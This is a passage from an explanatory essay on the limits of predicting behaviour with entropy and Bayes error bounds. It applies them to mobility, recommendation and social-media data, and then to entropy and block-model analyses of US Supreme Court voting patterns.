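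But the ceiling was too low for some of the other users. Kulkarni and colleagues list the average accuracy of the simplest Markov chain as 91%, which is above the ceiling, and the excess came from the non-stationary trajectories. They find this puzzling because they take "stationary" to mean that people stay still, and people who move around more should be harder to predict. But in statistics, a stationary sequence is one whose patterns don't change over time. If Lu and colleagues meant this, the result is much less surprising. The person who moved house, for example, has a non-stationary record, but is very easy to predict and likely to get a ceiling that is too low.

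### Better estimates

One way to avoid these problems is to estimate the best possible accuracy without using entropy. The Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate that any classification method could reach with the information available. *Equivalence between Time Series Predictability and Bayes Error Rate* (2022) proves that the best possible accuracy in forecasting a sequence is one minus this rate. The proof treats each past choice as the label for the history before it. In the sequence HWG, the history HW has the label G. Forecasting the next choice is then a classification problem, so the best possible accuracy and one minus the Bayes error rate have the same definition.

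The theorem is useful because statisticians already have many ways to estimate the Bayes error rate. For example, a nearest-neighbour rule finds the most similar history elsewhere in the record and predicts the choice that followed it. With two options and enough data, the rule's error rate is at least the Bayes error rate R and at most 2R(1 − R). If the rule is wrong 20% of the time, R must be between 11% and 20%, so the best possible accuracy is between 80% and 89%.

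The survey by Xu and colleagues describes tests on artificial sequences, whose true predictability was known because the researchers had written the rules that generated them. In one type of sequence, each new symbol usually copied one of the previous few and was otherwise random. The entropy method's estimates varied widely with the length of the sequence and were sometimes far from the true value. The upper and lower bounds from the Bayes error rate enclosed the true value, and their average was close to it. *BER-PEF* (2026), which applies the Bayes error rate to location data, points out that estimates for real people can't be checked this way because nobody knows the true predictability of their movements.

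For yes-or-no choices, entropy alone can still narrow the best possible accuracy to a fairly small range. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) bounds the lowest possible error rate between the value implied by Fano's inequality and half the entropy rate. At 0.8 bits, the best forecaster is therefore wrong between 24% and 40% of the time, and right between 60% and 76%. The 60% floor is slightly higher than the 57% given by the general formula in the previous section.

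No formula that uses only the entropy rate can narrow this range, because people at both ends of it are possible. Someone whose next choice has 76/24 odds after every history is at the top, and the person in the earlier example, whose next choice is a coin toss after 80% of histories, is at the bottom. To tell them apart, the analyst needs to know how the uncertainty varies from one history to the next.

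Product recommendations need other repairs, because N has no clear value there. One keeps N but no longer treats all the runners-up as equally likely. In several recommendation datasets, the probability of the k-th most popular item was roughly proportional to k^(−0.6), which makes the second item about 66% as likely as the first. Using these ratios for the top few items gives a lower ceiling. However, the ratios come from overall popularity. If they differ once a particular user's history is taken into account, the new ceiling could be below the true limit.

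Xu, Ding and Li avoid N by using their floor of 1/2^S. They compared this floor with the best accuracy that trained recommendation models had reached on 11 real datasets. The two measures ranked the datasets similarly, with a rank correlation of up to 0.914. The floor therefore seems to be a good way to tell which datasets are harder, but it can't be used to measure how much room for improvement is left.

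A more basic difficulty is that entropy is a property of a random process, while the analyst has only one record of what one person did. Merhav (2026) proves a version of Fano's inequality for a single sequence, without using probabilities, in *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime*. This version replaces entropy with a Lempel-Ziv measure of how compressible the sequence is, and the probability of error with the actual share of errors.

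Merhav's main result, about a device that decodes a message from a noisy signal, holds only if the device has limited memory. With unlimited memory, the device could store the noise in advance and subtract it. Merhav doesn't apply the result to forecasting people, but the same problem arises there. Someone who has memorised a person's entire record can "predict" all of it, so a single record has no limit on accuracy below 100% unless the forecaster is restricted in some way.

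### Why a 20% ceiling does not mean that 80% of choices are random

A forecaster will guess some random choices correctly by luck. Every toss of a fair coin is random, for example, yet the limit on predicting the tosses is 50%, not zero. So if nobody can predict more than 20% of a person's choices, it doesn't follow that the other 80% are the random ones.

One of the artificial sequences in Xu, Yin and colleagues' study makes it possible to work out the numbers. At each step, the next place follows a fixed route with probability p, and is a random draw from all m places with probability 1 − p. The best forecaster always predicts the next place on the route. This is right whenever the person follows the route, and also when a random draw happens to land on it, so the accuracy is

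p + (1 − p)/m

If the accuracy is 20%, random draws make up 81% of the steps when there are 64 places to choose from, 89% when there are ten and 100% when there are five. Subtracting the accuracy from 100% therefore gives roughly the share of random choices only when there are many options. For yes-or-no choices the result is far too low. With a ceiling of 75%, subtraction gives a quarter, but half of the choices would be random.

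Even this calculation assumes that whatever the forecaster can't predict is random. Suppose someone rolls dice to write a year's schedule of lunches at five restaurants and follows it exactly. A forecaster who hasn't seen the schedule can be right only 20% of the time, but a colleague with a copy can be right every day. A 20% ceiling therefore doesn't show whether any of the choices were random when they were made.

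### Missing facts that look like noise

Case factors can have the same effect as the hidden schedule. The justice from the end of the previous section sides with the petitioner 70% of the time, and the justice's past votes leave 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the next one.

Now suppose the government supports the petitioner in half of the cases. The justice votes for the petitioner in 95% of those cases and in 45% of the others. A forecaster who knows the government's position has 0.29 bits of uncertainty in the first group and 0.99 bits in the second, or 0.64 bits on average. The forecaster is right 75% of the time by guessing "petitioner" in the first group and "respondent" in the second. Knowing the government's position removes about a quarter of the uncertainty that had looked like noise.

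In general, if X is the vote, Z is the record of past votes and Y is a set of facts about the case, then

H(X | Z, Y) ≤ H(X | Z)

The two sides are equal only if the facts add nothing to what the past votes already show. The uncertainty left after using every available fact is therefore only an upper limit on how much of the behaviour is random, because some of that uncertainty may come from unrecorded facts.

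The example also shows the value of calculating accuracy directly where possible. Fano's inequality gives a ceiling of 84% for an entropy of 0.64 bits, but a forecaster with this information can reach at most 75%, because the average entropy does not reflect the difference between the two groups of cases.

The inequality is about true uncertainty, and estimates from a limited record can differ greatly from it. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, while a justice hears about 60 argued cases a year, so almost every case would have its own combination. An analyst who counted the votes for each combination would find no uncertainty, because each combination would have only one vote. The estimated ceiling would be 100%, and it would be no use for predicting the next case. Xu and colleagues warn that estimates of conditional entropy can be severely biased when there are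 many possible combinations and few observations. The obvious safeguard is to test the forecasts on cases that the analyst didn't use to build them.

More data can also change what there is to predict. According to Xu and colleagues, Teixeira and colleagues combined people's check-ins on Instagram and Foursquare and found no significant improvement in predictability. This is consistent with the inequality, which is about having more information on the same choices, because the combined sequence also contains more choices to predict. Foursquare check-ins mostly followed people's routines, while Instagram check-ins were often at sociable or photogenic places.

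### What friends' posts reveal

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) studied how much someone's friends reveal about what that person will write. According to Xu and colleagues, Bagrow's team collected more than 30 million tweets from 927 Twitter users and each user's 15 most frequent contacts, covering at least a year. They treated each person's tweets as one long sequence of words, and the task was to predict the user's next word.

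Their measure, cross-entropy, is a variation on the Lempel-Ziv estimator. For each word in the user's tweets, it finds the longest stretch starting there that also appears in a friend's earlier posts. If these stretches are long, the friend's posts contain a lot of information about what the user will write. Only earlier posts count, so a forecaster could have had the information in time. With several friends, the measure uses the longest match from any of them.

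The average uncertainty about a user's next word, given their own earlier tweets, was 6.6 bits, and the ceiling on prediction accuracy was 53.8%. Tweets from the user's eight or nine closest contacts were enough to match this without any of the user's own. Extrapolating to more contacts, the researchers estimated that the ceiling would level off at 60.8% with friends' tweets alone and at 64.0% with the user's own tweets added. Friends' tweets alone would therefore provide 95% of the predictability available from all the tweets combined, so not posting would do little to protect a user's privacy.

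With an entropy S of 6.6 bits and a vocabulary of thousands of words, Fano's inequality is a very loose bound. The entropy alone puts the best possible accuracy somewhere between about 1% (the floor, 1/2^S) and 54%, so these ceilings don't mean that anyone could guess half of a user's words. The comparison between sources is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the same method produced all of them.

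The results also don't show that friends influence what people write. Friends may use the same words because they follow the same news or have the same interests. Chen and colleagues, whose work the survey also describes, studied this question using the places people visit. They compared each person's friends with strangers who had been to some of the same places but had never interacted with the person. The closest friend's movements gave a median ceiling of 17.4%, and the most informative stranger's gave 12.4%. But three strangers together gave 19.6%, more than the closest friend. The strangers' movements were informative presumably because people who go to the same places tend to have similar routines.

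## Measuring variety in group votes, and why it does not reveal the winner

A forecaster can try to predict which members of a group will vote together, or which side will win. A court can be easy to predict in one of these respects and hard in the other. The best-known attempt to measure the Supreme Court's predictability with entropy deals only with which justices vote together.

Lawrence Sirovich, a mathematician at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, published *A Pattern Analysis of the Second Rehnquist U.S. Supreme Court* in June 2003. The title refers to the nine justices who served together under Chief Justice William Rehnquist from 1994. According to *Supreme Court Independence, by the Numbers* (Gugliotta, 2003), Sirovich chose them after reading that no group of justices had stayed together so long since 1823.

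### The 256 voting patterns

Sirovich listed the justices alphabetically and wrote each case as nine numbers, with 1 for each justice in the majority and −1 for each in the minority. A unanimous case is nine 1s. *Bush v. Gore*, the 5–4 decision that settled the 2000 presidential election, is (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1), because Breyer, Ginsburg, Souter and Stevens dissented.

This code is the same whichever party wins, so the 512 possible combinations of votes reduce to 256 voting patterns, which record only who voted with whom. One pattern is unanimous, nine have one dissenter, 36 have two, 84 have three and 126 have four.

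Sirovich counted how often each pattern occurred in 468 cases from the terms that began in 1994 to 2001. He then used the shares as probabilities in the formula −Σ p log₂ p and got 3.68 bits, which is the uncertainty of a choice among about 13 equally likely patterns. A blog summary that shares the paper's title, *A pattern analysis of the second Rehnquist US Supreme Court* (2006), lists some of the counts, from which we can work out what each pattern contributes:

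| Voting pattern | Cases | Share | Contribution to entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine agree | 220 | 47.0% | 0.51 |
| The five conservatives outvote the four liberals | 45 | 9.6% | 0.32 |
| Stevens dissents alone | 21 | 4.5% | 0.20 |
| O'Connor joins the four liberals to make a majority | 18 | 3.8% | 0.18 |
| Kennedy joins the four liberals to make a majority | 9 | 1.9% | 0.11 |
| Every other pattern | 155 | 33.1% | 2.35 |

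The patterns in the last row cover only a third of the cases but contribute almost two-thirds of the entropy.

### What 4.68 "ideal justices" means

Sirovich gave the figure a scale by comparing the Court with two imaginary ones. On the omniscient court, every justice always makes the right decision, so every case is unanimous and the entropy is zero. On the platonic court, every justice finds the arguments on both sides equally good, and each vote is like an independent toss of a fair coin. All 256 patterns are then equally likely, so the entropy is log₂ 256, or 8 bits.

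The Rehnquist Court was far from platonic. It split 5–4 in 15% of Sirovich's cases and was unanimous in 47%, whereas nine coin tossers would split 5–4 in 49% of cases and be unanimous in one in 256. A footnote in *CompLex* (2024), a review of complexity science in law, gives similar figures for the Supreme Court, with roughly half of decisions unanimous and fewer than a fifth split along the obvious ideological lines.

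A platonic court with k justices has 2^(k−1) possible voting patterns and therefore k − 1 bits of entropy. An entropy of 3.68 bits thus corresponds to a court of 4.68 coin tossers, which Sirovich calls ideal justices. Wade (2003), in *A Mathematician Crunches the Supreme Court's Numbers*, explains that if two of the nine justices were twins who always voted alike, the Court would in effect have eight members.

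A court can have a low score without containing alliances. Suppose nine justices vote independently and each sides with the petitioner in 90% of cases. The entropy of their voting patterns is about 4.2 bits, so they would count as 5.2 ideal justices. They agree so often only because they all lean the same way. Detecting voting blocs takes a separate test.

### Leaving out the unanimous cases

Gugliotta reports that the score rose from 4.68 to 6.2 when Sirovich left out the unanimous cases, which he suggested were "no-brainers". We can roughly reproduce this by splitting the entropy into two parts. One is the uncertainty about whether a case is unanimous, which is 1.00 bits for a 47/53 split. The other is the entropy of the divided cases, weighted by their 53% share:

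3.68 = 1.00 + 0.53 × (entropy of the divided cases)

The divided cases therefore have about 5.06 bits of entropy, or 6.1 ideal justices, slightly below the reported figure. That is equivalent to 33 equally likely patterns instead of 13, so when the justices disagree, the line-up is much harder to guess than the overall figure suggests.

Unanimous cases may not be easy ones. Lee, Broedersz and Bialek (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court*, found little sign that they form a separate class. Unanimous and divided cases came from much the same mix of lower courts. They also cite evidence from the Court of 1874–1887, where at least one justice dissented in 40% of the votes at the private conference but in only 9% of the published ones. Some unanimous decisions of that period therefore began as disagreements, though practice may have changed much since.

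Differences in how often courts are unanimous also make their scores harder to compare. Wade gives the Court of 1959–1961 under Chief Justice Earl Warren a score of 5.16 and the Rehnquist Court 4.68, and describes the earlier Court as somewhat more diverse. But if the Rehnquist Court had been unanimous in only 36% of cases, the average Lee and colleagues found across 18 periods of unchanged membership, and had split in its usual ways in the rest, its score would have been 5.18. A difference of this size could therefore come entirely from how often the justices were unanimous.

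### Edelman's objections

In *The Dimension of the Supreme Court*, Edelman, a professor of mathematics and law at Vanderbilt University, welcomed the use of entropy but objected that Sirovich had discarded 30% of the Court's decisions. Sirovich had left out unsigned decisions without a full record of the vote, cases in which a justice was absent, and cases in which a justice voted differently on different parts. Dropping the last group is hard to justify in a study of variety, because the justices divided in the most complicated ways in those cases. Including them would probably have raised the entropy, although Edelman didn't calculate by how much.

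Edelman also objected to counting judgments instead of opinions. In *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 case that struck down laws against sodomy, six justices voted for the same result. Five of them held that all such laws violated due process. O'Connor relied on equal protection and would have struck down only the laws that applied solely to same-sex conduct. Sirovich's method puts her in the majority with the other five, despite these differences in reasoning and scope.

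Edelman therefore counted coalitions, meaning groups of justices who signed the same opinion. For the terms that began in 1994 through 2000, he got 5.87 bits, or 6.87 platonic justices. He conceded that this might overstate the variety, since two opinions can differ without disagreeing much about the law. He said that if he had to choose a number, he would probably average his figure with Sirovich's, which gives 4.78 bits, or 5.78 justices.

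I don't think an average of the two means very much, because they measure different things.

A case can produce several opinions, so 5.87 bits is the uncertainty about which justices signed an opinion picked at random, while 3.68 bits is the uncertainty about how the nine justices divided over the result. The second figure is the one needed to predict votes, though studying how the Court develops the law probably requires a measure more like the first.

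However one counts, Edelman's last point holds: entropy depends on how often each pattern occurs, not on what the pattern is. A court that always split 5–4 with the same five justices in the majority would have zero entropy, like a court that was always unanimous. Edelman expects the divided court would lose political support much faster. High entropy does not mean good judging either, since nine justices who voted by flipping coins would reach the maximum.

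### Too few cases for 256 probabilities

Sirovich had 468 cases to estimate 256 probabilities. Twelve patterns covered 377 of the cases and only 30 patterns occurred more than once, so most of the probabilities are estimated from one case or none.

Using observed shares as probabilities underestimates entropy on average. Suppose we toss a fair coin twice. Half the time both tosses land the same way and we estimate zero bits, and half the time they differ and we estimate one bit. The average estimate is half a bit, while the true entropy is one bit. Similarly, a platonic court that decided 468 cases would appear to have about 7.55 bits of entropy instead of 8.

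A standard approximate correction adds (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, where n is the number of cases and K is the number of patterns the court could produce. Nobody knows K for the Rehnquist Court. If all 256 patterns were possible, the correction would be 0.39 bits. The counts above imply that at most 85 different patterns occurred, and using 85 gives 0.13 bits. The corrected entropy would be between 3.8 and 4.1 bits, or 4.8 to 5.1 ideal justices, so giving 4.68 to two decimal places overstates its precision.

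Lee and colleagues corrected for the bias without choosing K. They drew random samples of different sizes from a court's record, calculated the entropy of each, and extended the trend to an unlimited number of cases. The correction was below 10% for all 18 periods they studied, including one with only 91 votes. It stays small because a few patterns account for most cases.

### Two dimensions or one

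Sirovich also looked for a simpler way to describe the voting patterns. Edelman explains the method with a court of five judges, A to E, on which A and B always vote together, as do C, D and E. A case on that court can be described by one number, which records whether A and B are in the minority. The groups on a real court are less rigid, but a few numbers may still describe a case approximately.

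The nine numbers for each case are the coordinates of a point in nine-dimensional space. Sirovich used singular value decomposition, which finds the plane with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points. One direction of the plane was close to the unanimous pattern and the other to the 5–4 split between conservatives and liberals. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in the University of Pennsylvania's *Linear Algebra and the Supreme Court*, a two-dimensional space describes the margins of all the decisions.

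Getting the margin right is a weak test, as Edelman showed with *Lawrence*. He coded it as 5–4, counting only the justices who joined the majority opinion, and found the closest point on Sirovich's plane:

| Justice | Edelman's code | Closest point on the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Breyer | 1 | 0.92 |
| Ginsburg | 1 | 1.02 |
| Kennedy | 1 | −0.32 |
| O'Connor | −1 | −0.15 |
| Rehnquist | −1 | −0.65 |
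| Scalia | −1 | −0.91 |
| Souter | 1 | 0.89 |
| Stevens | 1 | 1.20 |
| Thomas | −1 | −0.92 |
| **Sum (the margin)** | **1** | **1.09** |

The margin is almost exactly right, but Kennedy is on the wrong side. If we read each justice's vote from the sign, the plane gets eight of the nine votes right but gives the other side a 5–4 majority. It makes the same kind of mistake with O'Connor when she joins the four liberals. These two line-ups account for 27 of the 72 decisions that split 5–4 in Sirovich's data. Feldman warns that forecasts can similarly get most of the votes right and still miss the winner if they get a pivotal justice wrong.

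Coding votes by majority and minority causes part of the problem. If O'Connor leaves the conservatives in a 5–4 case, only she changes sides, but the other eight justices all switch between majority and minority. By Sirovich's measure, the two 5–4 patterns are 5.66 units apart, while the conservative 5–4 pattern is only 4 units from a unanimous decision, even though four justices' votes differ.

The political scientist Keith Poole replied to Sirovich within weeks in Voteview's *The Unidimensional Supreme Court* (2003). Political scientists usually give each justice an ideal point, an estimated position on a scale that normally runs from liberal to conservative. Each case divides the scale at some point, and the justices on one side of that point vote against those on the other. Researchers normally leave out unanimous cases because they give no information about the justices' relative positions.

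Sirovich had included the 220 unanimous cases, and Poole argued that Sirovich's first dimension simply reflected them. That dimension gave all nine justices nearly the same value. The second dimension ran from Stevens at −0.45 to Thomas at 0.41 and matched the usual liberal-to-conservative order. When Poole analysed how often each pair of justices disagreed, using a method that removes what all nine have in common, one dimension was enough and the order was the same.

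Poole also fitted a single line to the votes in 293 divided cases, and it classified 93.1% of individual votes correctly. Guessing that every justice joins the majority would get about 72% right, judging by the improvement Poole reports. Adding a second dimension raised accuracy to 97.0%, mainly by fitting Breyer and O'Connor better, but Poole thought this dimension was probably fitting noise.

The 93% is a share of votes, although Gugliotta gives it as a share of the Court's opinions. The line misplaced 181 votes across the 293 cases. If each error fell in a different case, the line would have fitted only 112 cases, or 38%, without a mistake. The method also uses the justices' actual votes to set where the line is divided, so its accuracy shows how orderly the votes were, not how well anyone could have forecast them.

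A strictly one-dimensional court could produce only nine patterns, one unanimous and eight that split the row of nine justices at a single point. Its entropy could not exceed log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, which is below Sirovich's 3.68. Some real line-ups clearly don't fit one dimension. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi*, a 2003 case about Holocaust-era insurance, the dissenters were Ginsburg and Stevens from the liberal end and Scalia and Thomas from the conservative end.

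Adding a second dimension doesn't account for every split either. *Computational Geometry and the U.S. Supreme Court* (Giansiracusa and Ricciardi, 2018) places the justices on a two-dimensional map, but no straight line on it separates the majority from the dissenters in *Ginzburg v. United States*, a 5–4 decision from the 1965 term. The dissenters were Douglas on the far left, Harlan on the far right, the right-leaning Stewart and the centrist Black. Giansiracusa and Ricciardi suggest that a justice's vote may depend on the strength of the legal argument as well as its ideological position, but the main version of this idea allows exactly the same line-ups as without it.

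Poole and Sirovich disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Sirovich treats the tendency to agree as a dimension, while Poole removes it and studies what is left. *Valence and interactions in judicial voting* finds a similar combination in the Court under John Roberts, where the two main kinds of voting pattern are near-unanimity and a 6–3 ideological split. Neither description shows which party will win.

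### Separating the pattern from the winner

The full vote in a case records which party each justice supported. It contains the voting pattern and the winner, and nothing else: if we know who was in the majority and which party the majority supported, we know all nine votes. The probability of a full vote is therefore the probability of its pattern multiplied by the probability of that winner given the pattern. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all cases gives

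H(full vote) = H(pattern) + H(winner | pattern)

The last term can't exceed one bit, since there are only two possible winners. Sirovich's 3.68 bits is an estimate of H(pattern) alone. It places no limit on the other term, as four imaginary courts show:

| Court | Pattern (bits) | Winner given the pattern (bits) | Full vote (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unanimous, with a coin toss deciding the winner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
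| Always the same five against the same four, with a coin toss deciding the winner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The petitioner always wins, and all 256 patterns are equally likely | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Platonic court | 8 | 1 | 9 |

If the justices on the first court tossed one coin before each case and all voted as it landed, a forecaster could be certain that they would agree but would name the winner correctly only half the time. The third court's line-ups are as varied as if each of its nine justices tossed a separate coin, but anyone can predict that the petitioner will win.

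The nine independent justices who each side with the petitioner 90% of the time are a less artificial version of the third court. Their voting patterns have 4.2 bits of entropy, more than Sirovich found for the real Court, but the petitioner wins 99.9% of their cases. The omniscient court has zero bits of entropy, yet if the right answer favours the petitioner in half of the cases, a forecaster who doesn't know the right answer can only guess who wins.

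The formula also reconciles Sirovich's figure with the entropy of about 5 bits that Lee and colleagues report for the full vote. They counted every case twice, once as it happened and once with yes and no swapped, so both directions were equally likely for every pattern. Because of this doubling, the direction of the vote accounts for one of the 5 bits. The remaining 4 or so describe the pattern, which agrees with the corrected range of 3.8 to 4.1 bits for Sirovich's data.

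The petitioner's long-run win rate, which Feldman puts at 66% or more, gives a rough idea of the uncertainty about the winner in the real Court. SCOTUSblog's *Summary Table for Data*, which covers one term of the same nine justices Sirovich studied, lists 49 of 74 decisions (also 66%) as reversing or vacating the lower court's judgment. For a forecaster who knows only this rate, the entropy of the winner is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. Knowing the pattern as well could lower this but not raise it. Sirovich's uncorrected figure for the pattern is 3.68 bits, so at this win rate the full vote would have between 3.68 and 4.60 bits of entropy.

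The Rehnquist Court had 46% of the uncertainty about the voting pattern that a court of coin tossers would have, but up to 92% of the uncertainty about the winner. Always predicting a unanimous decision would have given the right pattern in 47% of Sirovich's cases, compared with 0.4% on a court of coin tossers. Always predicting that the petitioner will win is right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% on the coin-tossing court.

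Knowing that the justices will agree may not help much in predicting whether their decision will be liberal or conservative. Lee and colleagues also coded the Rehnquist Court's votes by political direction. In their model of those votes, unanimous and nearly unanimous decisions were about 25% more likely to be conservative than liberal, a split of roughly 56 to 44. Someone who knew in advance that a decision would be unanimous or nearly so would still have had 0.99 bits of uncertainty about its direction.

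## Testing for stable voting blocs

Justices can vote together often without forming a voting bloc, because many of their cases may be one-sided. To show that a bloc exists, an analyst has to find particular justices siding together more often than they would by chance, given how close the cases were.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo look for blocs by hiding one vote at a time and testing how well their model predicts it from the other eight justices' votes and the record. They do this first for a real court and then for an artificial one that has no blocs. If the real votes are easier to predict, something about how particular justices vote must persist from case to case.

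They treated each period of unchanged membership as a separate court. They kept only signed decisions in which every justice either joined the majority or dissented, and dropped any case with a concurrence. The sample therefore probably leaves out some of the Court's more complicated disagreements, as Sirovich's did.

### The ideal court

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo call the artificial court an ideal court. In each case, all nine justices have the same chance q of siding with the petitioner, and they vote independently. In an easy case q is close to 0 or 1 and the vote is usually unanimous, while in a hard case q is near 0.5 and the justices usually split. Sirovich's platonic court, where every vote is a coin toss, is an ideal court that hears only hard cases.

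The justices on an ideal court have no ideology. They disagree only because their information is imperfect, and every case raises new issues, so their earlier votes don't help predict who will agree with whom in the next case.

The researchers built an ideal court from a real one by shuffling the votes within each case. A 6–3 decision stays 6–3 and the same party wins, but any three of the nine justices can be the dissenters.

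The October 2025 term had sixteen 6–3 decisions. There are 84 possible trios of dissenters, so randomly shuffling the votes within each case would put the three Democratic appointees together in dissent about 0.2 times on average. By Tribe's count of party-line votes, they dissented together 13 times.

### Following the majority

On an ideal court, the other eight votes help predict the ninth only by providing information about q. The best practical rule is to predict that the ninth justice sided with the majority of the other eight, and to toss a coin if they tied. An analyst who knew how q varies from case to case could do slightly better, but Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say that estimating this variation would take more than 150 cases.

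The accuracy of the majority rule depends only on the margin, so it is the same for the real court and its shuffled version:

| Full vote | Other eight votes, if the hidden justice was in the majority | Other eight votes, if the hidden justice dissented | Share of votes the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 8–0 | – | 100% |
| 8–1 | 7–1 | 8–0 | 89% |
| 7–2 | 6–2 | 7–1 | 78% |
| 6–3 | 5–3 | 6–2 | 67% |
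| 5–4 | 4–4 | 5–3 | 28% |

In a 5–4 case, hiding the vote of one of the five justices in the majority leaves a 4–4 tie, so the rule tosses a coin and is right half the time. Hiding a dissenter's vote leaves a 5–3 split, so the rule picks the majority's side and is always wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 5/9 × 1/2, or about 28%.

This is worse than tossing a coin for every vote, but it doesn't make the rule bad. A forecaster who sees a 5–3 split can't tell whether the full vote was 6–3 or 5–4. The rule is right in the first case and wrong in the second, so sorting the decisions by final margin puts all its errors on 5–3 splits in the 5–4 group.

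### How the block model works

The alternative to the majority rule is a stochastic block model, which sorts the justices into groups and the cases into groups. It assumes that the chance of a vote for the petitioner depends only on the justice's group and the case's group. In *Missing and spurious interactions and the reconstruction of complex networks* (2010), the same two researchers had used the method to find missing and false links in networks, such as the network of protein interactions in yeast. Predicting a hidden vote is similar to finding a missing link.

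Suppose one way of sorting the justices and cases groups Jackson with Kagan and Sotomayor, and the current case with nine earlier ones. The three justices cast 30 votes in these ten cases, all known except Jackson's vote in the current case. If 4 of the 29 known votes were for the petitioner, the model estimates the probability that Jackson votes for the petitioner as (4 + 1)/(29 + 2), or 16%.

If l of the r known votes were for the petitioner, the estimate is (l + 1)/(r + 2). This keeps the estimate from being too extreme when few votes are known. A single known vote for the petitioner gives an estimate of 67%, not 100%.

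The other eight votes help the model match the current case to earlier ones. If the six Republican appointees sided with the petitioner while Kagan and Sotomayor sided with the respondent, the closest matches are cases that divided the same way. The model would then predict that Jackson sided with the respondent, while the majority rule would predict that she sided with the petitioner.

Nobody knows the right way to sort the justices and cases, so the model averages its predictions over all of them. Nine justices alone can be divided into groups in 21,147 ways. Each way of sorting counts in proportion to its weight, which is the product of

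1 / [(r + 1) × C(r, l)]

over every pairing of a justice group with a case group. C(r, l) is the number of ways to choose l votes out of r.

For example, one justice might side with the petitioner in all four cases of a group, while another sides with the respondent in all four. If the model puts the justices in the same group, 4 of their 8 votes are for the petitioner and the weight is 1/(9 × 70), or 1/630. If it separates them, each has four identical votes and the weight is 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/25, which is about 25 times as large.

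If both had always sided with the petitioner, the weights would be 1/9 for one group and 1/25 for two, so keeping them together would count almost three times as much. The formula gives a split more weight only when the votes differ enough.

The 150 cases can be sorted in far too many ways to list, so the researchers used Metropolis sampling. In this method, a computer moves at random from one sorting to another and spends most of its time on those with the largest weights.

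Vallès-Català, Peixoto and colleagues (2017), in *Consistencies and inconsistencies between model selection and link prediction in networks*, found that averaging over many groupings predicted missing links better than using the single most plausible one. In every network they studied, averaging improved predictions more than switching to a more sophisticated model did.

### How well it predicts

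These are the results for the real courts:

| Votes predicted | Block model | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 83% | 71% |
| Divided cases (at least two dissenters) | 73% | 53% |
| 5–4 cases | 77% | 28% |

On the shuffled courts, the block model and the majority rule both predicted 71% of all votes correctly, and 53% of votes in divided cases. The block model's 12-point advantage on the real courts therefore comes from patterns that the shuffle destroys.

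By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 83% also means that the other eight votes and the record leave an average of at most 0.66 bits of uncertainty about the ninth. The true figure could be much lower, since a better method might predict more votes correctly.

The 5–4 result is impressive even though the 28% baseline is artificially low. An accuracy of 77% is about 6.9 correct votes out of nine. Even if the model predicted all five majority votes correctly, it must also have predicted almost two of the four dissenting votes correctly, on average. In each of those predictions, the other eight justices had split 5–3 against the dissenter.

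Most or all of the block model's advantage seems to come from the 5–4 cases. The majority rule gets 67% of votes right in 6–3 cases and 78% in 7–2 cases. Its 53% accuracy across divided cases therefore implies that between 35% and 50% of them were 5–4. The block model's accuracy in the 6–3 and 7–2 cases is then about 70%, roughly the same as the majority rule's. This is a back-calculation from rounded averages, but it leaves little room for a large gain outside the 5–4 cases.

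Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that the left-right divide does not fully explain their result, because the most common majority accounts for fewer than half of the 5–4 decisions. Majorities have varied on later courts too. In *Spatial Analysis of U.S. Supreme Court 5-to-4 Decisions*, Giansiracusa and Ricciardi (2018) found sixteen different five-justice majorities among the nine justices who served together until 2016, and only two were the expected liberal and conservative ones. In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne*, for example, Alito, Breyer, Kennedy, Roberts and Sotomayor outvoted Ginsburg, Kagan, Scalia and Thomas.

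I don't think this variety settles the question. When O'Connor joined the four liberals, for example, a forecaster who assumed two fixed camps would have predicted the wrong winner but still got 89% of the votes right. A left–right model might therefore have matched the block model's 77%. The researchers compared the two models only in principle. The only rule they tested on the same votes was the majority rule, which doesn't distinguish between justices.

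### Blocs or individual habits?

Shuffling the votes removes individual habits as well as blocs. A justice with no particular allies might still be in the majority in 90% of 6–3 cases, so guessing that this justice sides with the majority would be right 90% of the time. After shuffling, every justice is in the majority in two-thirds of 6–3 cases, and the same guess is right only 67% of the time. The justice therefore looks much more predictable than an ideal one, despite belonging to no bloc.

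A stricter comparison would keep each member's rate of voting yes as well as the total for each case. *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament* (2025) does this for legislators. It gives each member a probability of supporting each bill, chosen to match both the member's overall support rate and the bill's popularity. Random votes drawn from these probabilities show how often any two members would support the same bills by chance, and the paper links only pairs that did so significantly more often.

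Musciotto, Battiston and Mantegna (2021), in *Detecting informative higher-order interactions in statistically validated hypergraphs*, ran a test of this kind on 8,915 Supreme Court cases from 1946 to 2019. For each group size, they counted how often the same justices made up one side of a case, and compared this with how often they would if each justice had been on sides of that size as often as they really were, but with random partners. Many groups passed the test by appearing more often than this predicted, so individual habits of dissenting can't explain all the clustering. However, the formula pools cases from the whole period, so some groups may have passed partly because their members served at the same time.

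The groups that passed also had more similar liberalism scores than other groups of justices who had served together. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Musciotto and colleagues describe the scores as based on each justice's own votes, and justices who vote together will tend to have similar scores whatever the reason for their agreement.

### Comparing justices and courts

To compare justices and periods, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo define relative predictability as the block model's accuracy on the real votes divided by its accuracy on the shuffled ones. A value of 1 means the court does not differ from an ideal court on this measure. They use only divided cases, for which the overall accuracies of 73% and 53% give a ratio of about 1.4.

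Most justices had a relative predictability between 1.2 and 1.5. Arthur Goldberg had the lowest, at 1.02, though he served only briefly, and Thurgood Marshall had the highest, at 1.64. Democratic presidents nominated both, and the researchers found no sign that either party's nominees were generally more predictable.

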